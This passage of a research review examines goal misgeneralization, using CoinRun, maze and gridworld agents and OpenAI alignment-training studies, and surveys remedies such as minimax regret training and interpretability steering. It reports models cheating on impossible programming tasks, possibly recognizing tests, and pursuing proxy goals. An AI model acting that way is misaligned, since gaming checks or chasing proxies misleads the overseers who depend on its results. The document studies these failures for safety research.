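*Goal Misgeneralization* reports a similar result for the experiment with the misleading partner. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed its partner to the wrong spheres scored well below zero. But the researchers had programmed the partner to visit the spheres in the worst possible order. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs to the end sometimes bumps into the coin on the way, so it does slightly better than one that gets stuck at the start. Competence makes a wrong goal more harmful only when that goal conflicts with the intended one, rather than being merely unrelated to it.

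The argument is also clearest for systems in which one part predicts results and another rates them. The game-playing agents had no separate model of the world that anyone could improve. Ngo and colleagues add that a single network could learn several goals, some intended and some not, that interact in complicated ways. It might then be impossible to trace a failure to one wrong goal.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a repair that helps with both failures. Agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them may propose targets that make no sense in a new environment, which the paper treats as goal misgeneralization. Teaching an agent to judge more accurately whether it can reach a target makes it less likely to pursue a bad one. This judgment is also a capability, because the agent has to understand what it can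 do and how.

So the two failures can share a cause, but a single change that has opposite effects on them is enough to tell them apart. The wrong targets here also come partly from false beliefs about what is possible. That is closer to the misunderstandings Amodei and colleagues described than to an agent ignoring a coin in plain view.

The commenter who defended two measures under *2-D Robustness* also expected that failures of capability might disappear as systems get larger, while failures of alignment get worse. Researchers can test this prediction.

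### Tests on language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether language models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

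In tests of models from 2025 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. In one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Combining several answers to a question reduced variance without changing bias.

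Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as larger networks learning the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. This goes against the prediction that larger systems will stop failing from lack of capability but keep their wrong goals. But those networks had the correct objective in every training example, so the result may not apply where training leaves the goal ambiguous, as it did in CoinRun.

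Bias can also have causes other than a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer because it has a fact wrong shows pure bias, and so does a robot that gets stuck in the same corner every time. The researchers can measure bias only where they know the right answer, and they say finding hidden goals remains a separate task. Their method is useful for separating consistent failures from erratic ones, but some consistent failures are still failures of capability.

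Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses its abilities. Shah was one of the co-authors. They criticize earlier measures, including the agents-and-devices framework, for mixing the two. Their own measure compares a model's actual result with what it could have achieved:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with its capabilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

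In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was inaccurate. The researchers first tested how well the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. They used its errors to simulate the towers it should have been able to build. If random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers 17 and the model's own 16, its goal-directedness is 1/2.

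Most of the models scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. This is evidence that a failure can have a cause other than a lack of skill, as the first condition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires. But a model that stops measuring early may not be pursuing a different goal. It might also lack the ability to combine skills, which testing each skill separately would not reveal.

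The third of these studies also looked inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in a small maze described in text. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and more complicated, as one would expect if it lacked skill. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

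The model's behavior with keys is harder to classify. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key, but it reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key.

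This resembles the keys-and-chests agent, but the key attracted the model only weakly. The model's moves alone don't show whether the key was a minor goal or a distraction. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained simple programs to read the model's approximate map of the maze from its internal activity, including where it located itself and the goal. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. If a model heads for the place where it mistakenly locates the goal, its error is a false belief, but if its map is right and it heads for the key anyway, something else is influencing its choice.

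The 2016 example of the robot washing a pet lacked this kind of evidence. Such evidence is still far from a complete test, because the internal map is coarse and even an accurate map wouldn't by itself show what the model was trying to do.

### What "robustness" left out

In July 2020, a reader of the 2019 account asked on the Alignment Forum what it added to the familiar fact that machine learning systems can fail outside their training. The reader considered the maze with red doors a textbook example of such a failure, and questioned the need for a new name. Even a very simple classifier trained on red doors, the reader argued, could apply its rule perfectly to a test with blue doors and red objects, so its "capabilities" would generalize too.

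One of the 2019 account's authors agreed that pseudo-alignment is a robustness problem and said that the analysis mattered more than whether the problem was new. In the author's description, robustness problems include cases where capabilities generalize but objectives don't, and those cases include misaligned mesa-optimizers. The author's reason for naming each narrower group was that it is more worrying than the broader one.

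Another participant thought the main point was that capabilities could generalize when objectives didn't. People had known this was possible but paid it little attention, and those who said they worked on "robustness" weren't distinguishing failures of objectives from failures of capabilities. The participant admitted that the line between the two is blurry. This is only one person's recollection, but it fits the lava experiment of 2017, whose designers overlooked agents that have no incentive to become more robust.

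A third reply suggested defining the worrying cases by their effects. A system that reliably steers the world in some direction can do more damage than one that has merely fitted its rule to noise. The reply conceded that one could call these cases "impactful generalization failures" and not need a new term. But designers couldn't tell from a name based on impact whether to improve a system's skills or change its goal.

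The 2016 formula for distributional shift doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from other failures to generalize, because it measures only performance. Goal misgeneralization is therefore one kind of failure to generalize, but distinguishing it from the other kinds adds information that the formula leaves out.

MIRI's problem covers more of what the formula leaves out, because it is partly about uncertainty over goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows how this uncertainty relates to the later definitions. It calls a training environment ambiguous if the intended goal and a substantially different one both fit it, and proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. But its definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to remain robustly capable in the new situations, which MIRI's problem did not. A KWIK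 learner fails as soon as it gives one sufficiently wrong answer, whether or not anything acts skilfully on that answer.

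## Whether remedies from the older problems work on goal misgeneralization

If goal misgeneralization is an older problem under a new name, the remedies for that problem should work on it unchanged. Researchers have tried remedies from the work on distributional shift, inductive ambiguity and mesa-optimization, often on the same games where the failure was first demonstrated.

The results can't settle where the idea of goal misgeneralization came from. The same remedy can work on two different problems, so success doesn't show that goal misgeneralization is the same as an older problem. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the remedy may work badly on the older problem too.

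### Varied training data

The usual advice for distributional shift is to train on more kinds of situations. Langosco and colleagues tried this with a series of CoinRun agents. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal, and more randomness helped further. They separately counted how often each agent died or got stuck, to distinguish a loss of skill from a wrong goal.

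The same remedy worked in the gridworld with monsters. The agent that collected too many shields had trained on 25-step episodes and then played 200-step ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind researchers also trained one agent on 100-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes. The 100-step agent's training included time without monsters, and in 200-step episodes it behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

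We would expect these results if goal misgeneralization is a kind of distributional shift. But both remedies work by adding the missing situation to training, so someone has to know what is missing. The CoinRun agent had already trained on 100,000 different levels. Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position because they had fixed it themselves. A designer who didn't know about the proxy would have no reason to vary the coin's position rather than the background color or the number of enemies.

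### Can a language model find the missing variation?

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, for this job. They trained an agent in the cheese maze for two-thirds of its planned 75 million steps. Then they gave GPT-4 a description of the game and samples of the agent's runs, and asked how the set-up might fail to teach the intended goal. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the fact that the training didn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

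This result is encouraging, but the test was probably easier than a real case. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that they were concerned about how the goal would generalize, and its training data may have included accounts of the original maze experiment. GPT-4 also named other possible flaws, which the researchers set aside. A designer who didn't already know the answer would have had to investigate those too.

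The obvious next step would be to train the agent with the cheese in new places, but Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed the designers couldn't do this, perhaps because they had no reward function for the new mazes. The two researchers instead ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, without training it there, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model (a network that predicts such choices) on the answers and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

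They repeated this with the cheese confined to regions of ten different sizes during training. The new reward improved results for seven of the sizes and made little difference for the other three. It didn't help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same corner, the case most like CoinRun, because even a perfect reward can't distinguish between the two goals there.

The order of training may matter as well as its variety. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Most then went through a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers then showed each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached. The choices were coherent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more popular choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

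The agent tended to keep its preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. This suggests that a little more training may not remove a proxy that designers discover late, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

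The study also found that shape usually influenced the agents more than color, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line maze followed color. Rules of thumb about inductive bias evidently don't transfer well, even between mazes. But the researchers' small model of how a few preferences change during training accurately predicted the agents' choices, even after kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. Designers could use such predictions to decide what to vary in training, but so far the method covers only simple objects in mazes.

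### Training against the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a remedy that doesn't require knowing the proxy. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent does much worse than it could, and the agent trains on those. If the agent is ignoring the coin, these will include levels where the coin has moved.

The method depends on what the adversary looks for. Let π be the agent's policy and θ a level. The policy's expected value in that level is the total reward it earns on average,

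$$V(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary training tries to maximize the average of V over the training levels. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

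Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ G(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the coin is at the right end in 99% of CoinRun's training levels and somewhere else in the other 1%. Getting the coin scores 1 and missing it scores 0. One agent always goes right and always survives. The other goes for the coin but dies in 2% of levels.

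| Policy | Coin at the right end | Coin elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Get the coin | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Suppose again that training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best possible value. The best possible average is 1, so ordinary training accepts both policies, and the one that ignores the coin scores higher. The lowest possible maximum regret is 0, so minimax regret training accepts the policy that gets the coin and rejects the other by a wide margin.

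In the general proof, we assume that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy then plays every level as well as possible, so its largest regret is 0. If training brings the agent's largest regret within ε of 0, its regret is at most ε in every level, so its average regret is at most ε in any mixture of those levels. This bound holds however rare the moved coins were in training and however common they are in use.

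An adversary that minimized the agent's score wouldn't give this guarantee, because it could keep choosing levels where a wall makes the coin unreachable. Every policy scores 0 in those levels, so the agent would learn nothing. Regret is also 0 there, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

The researchers tested the idea in three small gridworlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels that could expose the proxy, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two existing adversarial methods. Robust prioritized level replay stores levels where the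 agent's regret seems high and trains on them again. ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to the stored levels.

With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In CoinRun, 2% had helped a lot, so designers can't count on a few exceptions being enough. All the adversarial methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when 1% of levels were exceptions, and some worked with even fewer.

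The methods began to fail when the revealing levels were very rare, because an adversary can't train the agent on a level it never finds. ACCEL changes existing levels, so it could in principle have created the revealing ones, but the changes allowed in the main experiments couldn't. When the researchers allowed changes that moved the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the original training levels contained no exceptions.

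The other difficulty is measuring regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do. The adversary used the highest score the agent had ever reached in each level as a substitute. In the levels that mattered, chests were scarce and the agent rarely happened to reach a high score, so the adversary's estimates of regret were too low. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. ACCEL worked well in all three gridworlds when a program calculated the best possible score exactly, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing.

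This is the strongest experimental support for treating goal misgeneralization as a kind of distributional shift. Researchers developed these adversarial methods to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels. The methods don't refer to goals or proxies, yet they reduced goal misgeneralization. Designers who use them don't have to think of moving the cheese themselves, but they still need an environment that can generate levels that reveal the wrong goal, and a correct reward for those levels.

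### Asking for help

Work on inductive ambiguity identification suggests a different remedy, in which the agent notices that it doesn't know what to do and asks. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tried this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right end and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They let the first agent play levels with randomly placed coins and gave it the mentor's next move whenever it asked.

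The agent asked for help when it seemed uncertain which move to make. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of the agent's most likely move, and set the threshold for asking based on typical values in training. The agent scored higher even when it rarely asked for help, and no measure was clearly better than the others.

The timing of the requests was less encouraging. The agent rarely asked when it came to the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the wall at the far right, where every training level had ended with a reward and this one didn't. By then it had usually passed the coin, so although it did react to something unfamiliar, it had already made the mistake.

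The researchers next used a program that flags unusual images, giving it either the picture on the screen or the agent's internal representation of that picture. Both versions did better than the five measures of uncertainty, especially the one given the internal representation. But neither clearly beat asking for help at random moments, which also beat all five measures. An agent that asks at random gets some of its help early in the level, while the coin is still ahead.

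To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which designers normally couldn't do. Each controller decided when to hand over to the mentor. Both did far better than the other methods, but they had learned different rules. The controller that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of the time) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

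The researchers suggest that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the representation could contain weak information about the coin that isn't useful to the controller. But if the coin is missing, that would explain why the agent didn't detect the ambiguity. In KWIK learning terms, its set of hypotheses would not have included "coin".

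In a larger test by the same four researchers, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments that included games, mazes and a simulated robot arm. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Controllers given the raw image usually did better than those given only the agent's internal representations.

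CoinRun was among the 19, but this time the test levels were harder and the coin's position wasn't the issue. Danesh and colleagues were therefore mainly testing whether agents notice that a task is beyond their skill. Their results make the failure in the earlier experiment weaker evidence about where goal misgeneralization came from. If agents are also bad at knowing when to ask for help under ordinary distributional shift, their failure to ask about the coin doesn't show that goal misgeneralization is a separate problem.

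### Learning several hypotheses at once

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained a classifier to learn several rules instead of one, so that the rules could be compared. In their example, all the cows in the photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so one rule might classify by the animal and another by the background. Once a network has learned both, the correct label for one photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

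Their network has several outputs, called heads, and each must label the training images correctly. The network also receives unlabeled images of the kind it will meet in use, and training pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on those. Simple disagreement wouldn't be enough, because a head could reverse another head's answers while still using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

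Lee and colleagues tested this on the waterbird images, after removing every training picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handled worst. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way got 34.8%. Using a person's labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. The new method got 82.4%.

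This is close to what MIRI wanted, because the right hypothesis was now among the candidates. The method also needed very few questions. In tests on images of birds and faces, it gained more from four labels than two alternatives did from 128.

But the method depends heavily on the unlabeled images. They have to include waterbirds on land, or the heads' predictions won't differ in a way that shows which feature each one uses. For CoinRun, that would mean collecting pictures of levels with the coin in other places. The designers wouldn't need to know that these pictures were important, which is an advantage over choosing what to vary, but they would need to have them. The method's results were also uneven. On a dataset of celebrity faces, its worst-case accuracy was 55%, while one older method reached 81% when tuned using labels for the misleading feature. And these tests all used classifiers,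 so they don't show that an agent could learn several goals this way and ask which to pursue.

### Looking inside the maze agent

The 2019 account of mesa-optimization placed the wrong objective inside the network, so a natural response is to look for it there. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. While that agent was training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze.

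They first studied its behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. They could predict whether it would do so in a given maze with 82.4% accuracy using just three distances. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps the mouse had to walk. The mouse was apparently drawn to cheese that was nearby on the screen, even with a wall in between.

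The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. The usual description, that the agent learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese, therefore seems too simple.

Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of the channels were active where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in these channels with those the network produced for another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

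The researchers could also steer the mouse by raising one of these 32,768 numbers, which made it head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This didn't work everywhere, and was less effective far from the mouse's usual path to the top right. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways to track it that they hadn't found.

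Inspection did locate something inside the network that influences which goal it pursues, which none of the behavioral tests could do. Mini and colleagues found representations of where the cheese was, which was part of the *intended* goal. They did not find the search through possible plans, or the explicit objective for scoring them, that the 2019 account described. They redirected the agent one maze at a time but didn't repair it.

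The maze agent has channels that respond to the cheese, while the CoinRun agent apparently doesn't detect the coin. A plausible explanation is that the cheese moved around within a small region during training, so the agent had to detect it to finish the maze, while the coin was always next to the wall. If so, inspecting an agent's network is least likely to reveal the intended goal when the proxy matched that goal perfectly in training.

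Inspection would be easier with a model designed to be readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple questions about what it observes. The agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner of a grid, past lava that never moved. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal, and tests with the goal and lava elsewhere confirmed this.

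When things moved, the agent in the study got stuck, as some agents did in DeepMind's 2017 lava test. By the definitions of both teams who demonstrated goal misgeneralization, that looks more like incompetence. Reading the policy was clearly useful, but it detected the older kind of failure rather than goal misgeneralization, as the study presents it.

Knowing what a system believes wouldn't be enough to predict its behavior either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that an agent's model of the world can help people predict its decisions in new situations, provided they already know what it is trying to achieve. That condition fails when the system has learned a different goal in training from the one intended.

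### Alignment training in language models

Designers of a language model can't vary everything during training that might change when the model is used, so they have to rely on good behavior in some situations carrying over to others. Two OpenAI studies from 2026 measured how far it carries over.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained the first copy on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that face a temptation and behave well, trained the second on documents about systems that behave badly, and left the third alone. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training.

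On multiple-choice questions like the situations in the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one that had read about good behavior first. In ordinary conversations, the good and bad documents had mostly similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither. When the copies had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly overall. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the model, whether the behavior described was good or bad. They used only one set of documents, which may have been too small, so other kinds of text might have a more lasting effect.

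Rewarding behavior directly worked much better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

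In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. On the impossible programming problems, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is nearly the reverse of CoinRun, where training that lacked variety in one respect produced a goal that failed elsewhere.

Varied situations alone don't explain the improvement, because Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant gains when they used the same conversations across all subjects but rewarded general helpfulness instead. Rewarding honesty may have worked because the language model had already learned from human writing what honesty looks like in many settings, so a small amount of reward could strengthen what it had learned. The CoinRun network, by contrast, had learned nothing about coins before training. If this explanation is right, inductive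 bias favored the intended goal in the language model and the proxy in the game.

However, these tests don't isolate goal misgeneralization. A model may give a false medical answer out of ignorance, and it might behave well because it recognizes a test. OpenAI says its midtraining experiment didn't control for test recognition, among other things.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement lasts when someone tries to undo it. They trained models to give bad medical advice, which in earlier research had made models behave badly on unrelated subjects. The model with the added conversations got worse at medicine, but its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The other model had no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits it rewarded.
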